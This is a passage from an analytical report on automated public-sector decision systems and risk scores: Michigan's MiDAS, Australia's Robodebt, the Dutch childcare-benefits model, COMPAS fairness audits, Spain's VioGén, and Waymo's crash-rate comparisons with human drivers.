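In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and others. When these didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or the answer didn't satisfy the program's rules, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case.

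The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute. Someone accused through MiDAS of wrongly taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money.

The agency later reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Computers alone had made roughly 40,000 of them, and the agency found that 85% of those were wrong. Officials had played some part in the other 23,000 or so, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 of the accusations were mistaken. An earlier review of some 22,000 automated findings had found 93% of them to be wrong.

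When officials were involved, the error rate was about half as high, but still close to 50%. They may have handled different kinds of case, though. These percentages are shares of the people accused, so they don't show how often MiDAS flagged an honest claimant, a distinction that hardly matters to the 44,000 people concerned.

### Australia: a year's income spread evenly

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016, relied on a simpler mistake. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

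Suppose a student spends the first half of the year on benefits, then earns A$26,000 from a job in the second half. She correctly reports no income for the first 13 fortnights. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme calculates that she was entitled to nothing and must repay A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

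People could correct the figures, but they often had to find payslips from years earlier to do so. Those who didn't respond got a debt based on the average. According to lawsuits over MiDAS, that system similarly spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks in that quarter.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings. But people move on and off benefits largely because their earnings change, so the method was least reliable for the group it covered. Before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that using averages this way didn't comply with the law.

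In the class action over the Robodebt scheme, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected A$751 million of that from about 381,000 people. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The Royal Commission also heard from two mothers, Jennifer Miller and Kathleen Madgwick, whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. The commission was confident that there had been other such deaths, but it didn't estimate how many. Accounts of Robodebt often cite a much larger number, the 2,030 people who died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a first letter. That figure includes deaths from every cause, and some of so many recipients would have died anyway,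 so it isn't a count of deaths the scheme caused.

MiDAS and Robodebt relied largely on fixed rules, including income averaging, that people had written and could have corrected by hand, so neither disaster was caused by a loss function. A model trained on verified debts might even have done less damage, because it could have learned that a mismatch between annual and fortnightly income is weak evidence of a debt.

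### The Netherlands: a learned score and a harsh rule

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning risk model from 2013 to choose which benefit applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, and the highest-scoring ones went to an official, who wasn't told why the score was high.

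One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority needed to know whether applicants were living in the country legally, but foreign citizens can live there legally too, and nationality is not evidence of whether someone is honest.

The label was also a poor proxy for fraud. An application could be incorrect because a parent had misunderstood a form, and the label didn't distinguish that from deliberate deceit. If officials had examined foreign parents more closely in the past, they would also have found more of those parents' mistakes, and a model trained on the results would have flagged the same families again. The public record doesn't show how much weight the model gave to nationality, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

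Much of the financial damage came from how officials and courts applied the law. Suppose a family received €9,000 towards childcare and had to pay €1,000 itself, but could prove only €700 of that. The tax authority could demand the whole €9,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A perfectly accurate model would have flagged this family, because the family's application was incorrect, and the family would still have faced ruin.

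Other families came under suspicion whatever their score. Fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers, including about 300 families in one case in 2014. Officials also singled out people by nationality in some of their own inquiries. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month, and tens of thousands of parents have since been officially recognised as victims.

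So the trained model partly determined whom officials checked, but it had very little to do with what happened to those people afterwards. Removing nationality from the inputs would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have protected a family once the tax authority found a €300 mistake.

### Who paid for the errors, and who learned of them

All these agencies could accuse the wrong person with few immediate consequences for themselves, and they had poor ways of detecting such mistakes.

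| | What made the accusation | Cost to the agency at the time | Whether the error came back as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Police face searches** | A trained model, then an officer's judgement | Little, unless the person sued | Mostly through defence lawyers, case by case |
| **MiDAS** | Largely fixed rules | Less than nothing, since penalties brought in money | Through appeals, lawsuits and a late review |
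| **Dutch benefits** | A trained model, fraud teams and a strict law | Little, since money recovered counted as success | Possibly as a wrong label |
| **Robodebt** | A fixed rule | Little, since debts counted as savings | Through tribunal rulings, which the department did not act on |

In the threshold rule $F/(F+M)$, $F$ is what a false flag costs the deployer. For the police, it was close to zero until somebody sued. In Michigan, it could be negative. If the agency spent $50 checking a claimant who was innocent but then paid an $8,000 penalty, it gained $7,950 from the false flag. Michigan's income from penalties rose many times over after MiDAS began, though that doesn't prove that anyone designed the system to raise money. The state later had to refund money, but that cost came years after the decisions. Amnesty found a similar incentive in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had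 to show that its fraud work recovered enough money to cover its cost.

Australia's government had the clearest warning, because people who appealed their debts won hundreds of times at an administrative tribunal, whose members held that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's upper level, which publishes its decisions, but it let these rulings stand and kept raising debts the same way. The lower-level rulings were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn of them. The government had such rulings for more than two years before the scheme stopped relying on averages.

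Police have less information about errors. A 2016 Georgetown study found that the Pinellas sheriff's office didn't audit how agencies searched FACES, according to *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools*. Dropping a charge doesn't automatically correct the software, because its developers train it on labelled photos, not on the outcomes of arrests. Police could still learn from their mistakes without retraining it if they logged every search, what officers did next, and whether the person turned out to be guilty. They could then see how often a "93% match" is right, at least for the suspects they investigated.

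A mistaken arrest can add misleading data to FACES, which includes mugshots. Unless someone removes it, an innocent person's booking photo can end up among the faces that later searches compare. Dillon needed nearly a year and the ACLU's help to clear the arrest from his record. In the case of "Nick", the police report was not expunged even though a judge had ordered it.

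## Statistical audits of criminal-risk scores

Criminal-risk scores are easier to audit than police face searches. A court may score thousands of defendants, and an outsider with access to the records can follow all of them for two years and count both false positives and false negatives. The best-known audit, by the news organisation ProPublica, started a long dispute in which both sides' main figures were roughly right.

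### COMPAS in court

Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, made COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the program that rated Brisha Borden at high risk. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, a prison manager, founded the company in 1989, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the company developed COMPAS in the late 1990s to help correctional staff plan and manage cases, not to guide sentencing.

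Courts later used COMPAS scores for other purposes. Broward County, Florida, mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence.

The questionnaire has 137 items, drawn from the defendant's answers and criminal records. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* maintains that most of them record what help a person needs and are not used in the risk score. The company has not published its full formula. The violence score is a weighted sum of five variables, including age, but outsiders don't know how the company chose the weights, so they can't tell what loss function, if any, it used.

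Defendants in Broward received separate COMPAS scores for the risk of any new offence, of violence and of missing a court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

### ProPublica's count

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of 11,757 people assessed before trial in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched names and birth dates to county criminal records up to April 2016. A person counted as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The reporters counted errors for 7,214 people, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

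| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False flags, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Misses, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on differences in COMPAS's error rates. COMPAS had flagged as higher risk 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested.

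Northpointe cited the last row. Flagged defendants of either race were about equally likely to be arrested again, so a judge could read the label the same way for both. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias on those grounds. Flores and colleagues, a separate team, also found that people with the same score had similar rearrest rates regardless of race.

The score was only moderately accurate for both races. It ranked a random pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites an experiment in which people with no expertise in criminal justice did about as well as COMPAS.

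### Why equal scores produce unequal errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's by arithmetic. Take a group of $N$ people and let $p$ be the share whom police will rearrest. FNR is the miss rate, the share of those future arrestees whom the score fails to flag, so it correctly flags $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ people. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police do rearrest. For every correct flag there are therefore $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags. Dividing by the $N(1-p)$ people whom police will not rearrest gives the false-flag rate, FPR:

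$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different rearrest rates, they can't also have the same false-flag rate and the same miss rate. The table shows two invented groups, each with a PPV of 60% and a miss rate of 35%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People whom police will rearrest | 500 | 400 |
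| Correct flags | 325 | 260 |
| False flags | 217 | 173 |
| People whom police will not rearrest | 500 | 600 |
| **False-flag rate** | **43%** | **29%** |

A county could make both error rates the same across the two groups, but a flag would then imply a different chance of rearrest in each group. If the rates of false flags and misses were both 35% in both groups, police would later rearrest 65% of flagged people in group A and 55% in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people from the two groups differently.

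In the same period, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They ask for three things:

- Among people in either group with a score of, say, 30%, about 30% have a new arrest.
- People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
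- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal rearrest rates. It can nearly meet all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem applies to any method of calculating the scores, including a judge's own estimates.

Changing the loss function cannot remove this conflict, but better prediction can reduce it. With a PPV of 90% and a miss rate of 10%, the false-flag rates in the example would be 10% and about 7%, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 14.

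The theorems do not settle whether unequal false-flag rates are unfair. Stevenson, a law professor quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, does not count them as a measure of racial bias. On this view, a group with more high-risk people will also have more people who get a high score and are not rearrested, even if the score treats every individual alike. But those people are still harmed. Chouldechova estimates the harm under a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty. If a flag added ten days in jail, Broward's Black defendants with no new arrest would have served about two days more on average than white defendants with none.

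### Mistakes in ProPublica's data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in the data that many academic users had missed. Anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of records, so ProPublica should have excluded them all. It excluded only those with no new arrest and kept 998 people who had one.

| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
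| Share with a new arrest | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 61% | 52% |
| The same, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| The same, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False-flag rate, Black defendants | 45% | 45% |
| False-flag rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

Correcting the data doesn't change the false-flag rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. The miss rates hardly change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but COMPAS looks worse than either ProPublica or Northpointe had thought, since nearly half the people it flagged had no new arrest. Northpointe used the same faulty data in its defence and didn't notice the problem.

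Critics also objected to counting "medium" scores as flags. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false-flag rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio between the rates. Matching people by name and birth date caused mistakes in just under 4% of a sample of 400 records, probably too few to account for the original 21-point gap.

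The data describe one county over two years. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), which re-analysed them, warns that they may not represent places with different policing. The data also lack facts such as a defendant's income or access to support.

### What an arrest leaves out

All these figures are based on arrests, and an arrest is a proxy label for a crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who committed no crime. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests for the same behaviour. The two groups' true reoffending rates could then be closer together than their rearrest rates, or further apart.

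There is good evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. Many researchers have therefore preferred to test scores against arrests for violence, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether those arrests are a better guide to offending. It used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, not including Florida, each with one victim and one offender.

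Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from geography. For simple assault, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them.

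A model trained on arrests would tend to rate a violent man in Memphis as safer than an equally violent man in Nashville, because Memphis police are less likely to catch him. The label would not include harm to his victims unless he was arrested. The problem is worse for rape, because police made an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded cases. Fogliato and colleagues warn that scores could severely underestimate the danger from sex offenders. Their data cover only crimes that police knew about, so the share of all crimes that lead to an arrest is probably even lower.

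*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a fact about a person to a model can improve its predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse. If two men have identical criminal records, but one is from a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other from a lightly policed one, the second man probably committed more crimes, because police in his neighbourhood catch fewer people. But police are more likely to arrest the first man again. A model trained to predict arrests will rate the first man higher if it uses the neighbourhood, which lowers its training loss but ranks the two men in the wrong order for their risk of committing crime.

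Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if rearrest is a biased measure of crime, scores can become less accurate at predicting rearrest without becoming less accurate at predicting crime. They offer this as a reply to the common objection that equalising error rates makes scores less accurate and so puts the public at risk. Using causal analysis, they also find that the Broward data are racially biased and that standard models increase the bias.

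The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the assumption that arrests exaggerate offending by Black people, which is plausible for drug crimes. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, arrests for assault and robbery understated it. COMPAS's general score combines all of these offences, so the overall direction of the label's error is hard to know.

### When the person scored low is dangerous

So far the people harmed have mostly been defendants. Someone whom COMPAS rates as low risk can also go on to hurt a stranger. In Broward, police rearrested 736 people for violent crimes within two years, and 347 of them had low scores for violence. The score also flagged 1,986 people as violent risks, of whom only about 20% had a new arrest for violence. (Barenstein notes that the violence data contain the same error as the rest, so the true percentage is probably lower.)

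Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 347, but it would also flag some of the 4,121 people with low scores who had no new arrest for violence. In estimates that Chouldechova cites, a miss costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false flag. Under the cost rule for thresholds, a court should then flag anyone whose risk is above 28% if the ratio is 2.6, or above 6% if it is 15. About 36% of all defendants have a new arrest of some kind, so a 6% threshold for the general score would flag nearly everyone.

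Spain's VioGén system shows how people can be harmed when a risk score is too low. Since 2007, police everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country have used it to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown jealousy. A statistical model gives some answers more weight than others and assigns the woman one of five risk levels, originally "negligible", "low", "medium", "high" and "extreme".

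A woman's risk level largely determines her protection. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, police check on women at medium risk within 30 days and women at high risk within a week, and they guard women at extreme risk around the clock.

### Deaths after low scores

The New York Times investigated VioGén in 2024, in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed 247 women whom the system had assessed. The government would not release the women's scores, but the reporters found scores for 98 of them in judicial reports. The system had rated 55 of those 98 at negligible or low risk. Some sources, such as *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo,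 2026), give the figure as 55 of 247, which makes the system look much better than it was.

One of the 55 might have been avoidable without any change to the model. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her at low risk. Her husband was free the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

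In 2016, after Stefany González Escarraman's husband punched and choked her, VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her.

The score rates the risk to the woman, but children can also be victims. In September 2018, a father killed his daughters Nerea and Martina, seven months after police dealt with a case that the system rated low risk, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

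Despite these deaths, the scores appear to have had some predictive value. In 2024 about 83% of active cases were at negligible or low risk, but those levels accounted for only 56% of the 98 killings. A woman at medium risk or above was almost four times as likely to be killed as one below it. This comparison is crude because risk levels change over time. It may also understate how well the model ranks women, because those at higher levels got more protection, which may have prevented some killings.

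The Interior Ministry gives further reasons for caution. Some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and some victims were killed by a different partner. The Ministry also argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. The 247 women killed were about 0.03% of the 814,000 who had reported violence. Even if a model placed half the killings among the riskiest 1% of cases, more than 98% of the women it flagged would not be killed.

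That last point is correct, but repeat violence is much more common. About 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported that they had been harmed again. The ministry also says that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15% after VioGén began. The software may have contributed to this drop, but so could new laws, more reporting and police training. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist in Seville who has studied the system, considers its effectiveness unclear.

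Police could not lower the thresholds and guard everyone, because about 20 new cases arrive each day in Seville province. An officer guarding one woman cannot guard another, so wrongly flagging a case as high-risk can also leave a third party in danger.

### Audits without the data

Officers can change a VioGén result, but they keep it about 95% of the time. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a group that examines the social effects of technology, argues that this leaves the decision to an algorithm. Eticas also audited RisCanvi, which scores prisoners in Catalonia, and reports in *Automating (In)Justice* that staff changed fewer than 5% of results. High agreement might also mean that officers usually find the score reasonable. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking officers for their own rating before they see the computer's, which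 the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo recommends.

Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit in 2018. When that audit didn't happen, the group reverse-engineered the system from public records and interviews with survivors. Juan José López-Ossorio, the ministry's head of research on gender violence, dismisses the result because Eticas didn't have VioGén's data. His criticism of the method is fair, but the ministry could have supplied the data. The ministry fears that an outside audit could endanger the women on file.

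Nobody outside the ministry can tell whether the main fault lay in the model's weights, its thresholds or the answers that officers entered. A loss function cannot correct for facts that the model never receives. Luz, a woman in southern Spain, repeatedly got low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her score rose to extreme when a specialist lawyer helped her.

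An audit with better access can find basic faults. Researchers at the University of Valencia examined Veripol, a program that Spain's National Police used to detect false robbery reports. Its developers had assumed that 57% of the reports were false, a figure based on the large number of unsolved robberies, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports*. A robbery victim could therefore appear to be lying because the police had not caught the robber. The program also analysed the officer's write-up rather than the victim's own words. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025) reported that the police had stopped using the program.

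### VioGén since the 2025 reform

In January 2025 Spain announced a new version, VioGén 2. It can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another reprint from The New York Times.

The following month, a woman named Lina died in a fire at her home in Benalmádena, and police arrested her former partner. VioGén had rated her risk as medium three weeks earlier, so her 30-day check was not yet due. A court had also refused her a restraining order.

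The new version has not ended the dispute. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were at high or extreme risk. This means that very few women get the strongest protection, but it is not by itself evidence of an error, because the right percentage depends on how many women at the lower levels are attacked again. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that a specialist prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool that month, while the units that should assess victims in depth were overloaded or did not yet exist.

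Most of the women killed by partners or former partners in Spain in 2026 never received a risk score. Of the 47 killed by 25 November, 34 had no earlier complaint on record, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026). Protection also failed women whose danger the courts had already recognised. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports that eight victims had restraining orders when they were killed. A more accurate score could have done little for either group.

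### What judges do with the scores

A wrong score harms someone only if it changes a decision. The judge in Escarraman's case cited her score, but Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Malaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women rated negligible or low risk and refuses them to women rated higher. No study has measured how much VioGén influences Spanish courts.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, in some cases but not in others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. Seeing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with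 high scores, but the data were preliminary.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their evaluation method to the same trial. They found that the score did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than the judges' decisions.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases there. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for different trends across the state. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations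 for leniency more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar, moderate scores.

COMPAS seems to have had more influence. Barenstein cites work by Cowgill on the Broward data, which found that crossing the threshold between risk categories noticeably affected bail. According to *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), a 2024 study by Williams, Papp and Brayne found that COMPAS reduced confinement overall but widened racial disparities.

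Estimated benefits are much larger in simulations than in any of these field studies. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants by the model's ranking could cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 25% with the same number in jail. "Crime" mainly meant missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

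The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail as well, until the detention rate matched that of stricter judges. This works if lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, which is plausible where courts assign cases by rota.

The larger assumption, that judges would follow the model's recommendations, mostly did not hold in Kentucky, and the judges may have had good reasons. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia judges often gave young offenders lighter sentences despite their high scores. Age is one of the best predictors of rearrest, so a model that minimises prediction error counts youth only against the defendant, while many judges also regard it as a reason for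 mercy.

The New York model was also more sophisticated than the simple scores that most courts use. A court might get some of its gains by adopting a better model and requiring judges to follow it. In Dane County, though, requiring judges to follow the existing score would have made bail decisions worse.

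## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Crash investigators can explain how a driverless car came to hit someone, but working out how often this happens requires both crash counts and miles driven. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Per mile, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, including crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, though the evidence about deaths is much weaker.

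### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

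| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

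(The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The others are its own.)

The pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist rows are the best evidence about third parties, because the injured person is usually outside the car. They total 24 crashes, compared with 201 expected. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A fleet that has seven pedestrian crashes might plausibly average as many as 14 over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the benchmark.

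Crashes between cars are harder to interpret because the federal reports give the worst injury in each crash but not who suffered it. Nobody can therefore separate injuries to Waymo's passengers from injuries to people in the other car.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven.

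The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles because counting crashes would be unfair to a single fleet. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo car that travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles would make its crash rate look twice as high as theirs.

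Drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury crash rate by about 1.5 to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes would be about 63 instead of 93, and Waymo's seven would be 89% below the expected number instead of 93%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction.

Waymo also weights the human benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense areas tend to have more crashes, so this can raise the benchmark considerably. The weighting is reasonable, because a taxi fleet that works downtown shouldn't be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs, but it makes the result depend on Waymo's model of where crashes happen.

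Waymo doesn't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are. But the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat.

The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerved to avoid the car and hit a wall, the injury would not be counted. Police records also leave out uninvolved vehicles, so the two sides are treated alike, but neither count includes all the harm to third parties.

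### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, did its own comparison of driverless and human crash rates for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) excluded driverless crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported.

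The researchers began with 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA, and excluded about a quarter, mostly because the incidents happened off public roads, involved a human driver or weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The statistical uncertainty range for that reduction is 60% to 75%. Fourteen of the crashes injured someone, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers.

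| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure means very little because it comes from two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Of the other three cities, San Francisco has the smallest reduction in IIHS's data, at 35%, but it has the largest of any city in Waymo's injury data, at 90%. This is partly because IIHS's 35% covers all reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's figures give a reduction of about 76%.

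Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco. The human benchmarks are 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for IIHS and 6.71 for Waymo, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. IIHS's benchmark is probably too low for busy city streets, but a reader who distrusts Waymo's weighting can use the IIHS figure and still find a large reduction.

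The study is too small to show much about the risk to pedestrians or cyclists. It found one pedestrian crash where human drivers would have had about four, three cyclist crashes where they would have had two or three, and one motorcyclist crash where they would have had two or three. The difference between the totals, five and about nine, could easily be due to chance. The strongest figures on third parties therefore come from Waymo itself, although it releases the underlying data and other researchers can repeat the calculation.

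A car that brakes for hazards that don't exist should be hit from behind more often, which was one of Uber's worries. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers. With only 13 such crashes, the reduction might be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

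The study relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. It is therefore not fully independent of the company, but neither connection is a good reason to dismiss it.

### Liability claims

Insurance claims provide a measure of harm that doesn't depend on crash reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues examined third-party liability claims, in which people ask the vehicle's insurer to pay for their losses, over 25.3 million driverless miles. The researchers used these claims as a proxy for crashes in which the vehicle was at fault, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024).

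Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average human driver. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars often have safety features such as automatic braking, so the second comparison makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage comes only from its modern vehicles.

Waymo published the study, which it carried out with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. "Third party" is broader in insurance than in this report, because it can include the taxi's own passengers. Someone who is hurt but never makes a claim doesn't appear in the data.

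### Missing mileage and company-written reports

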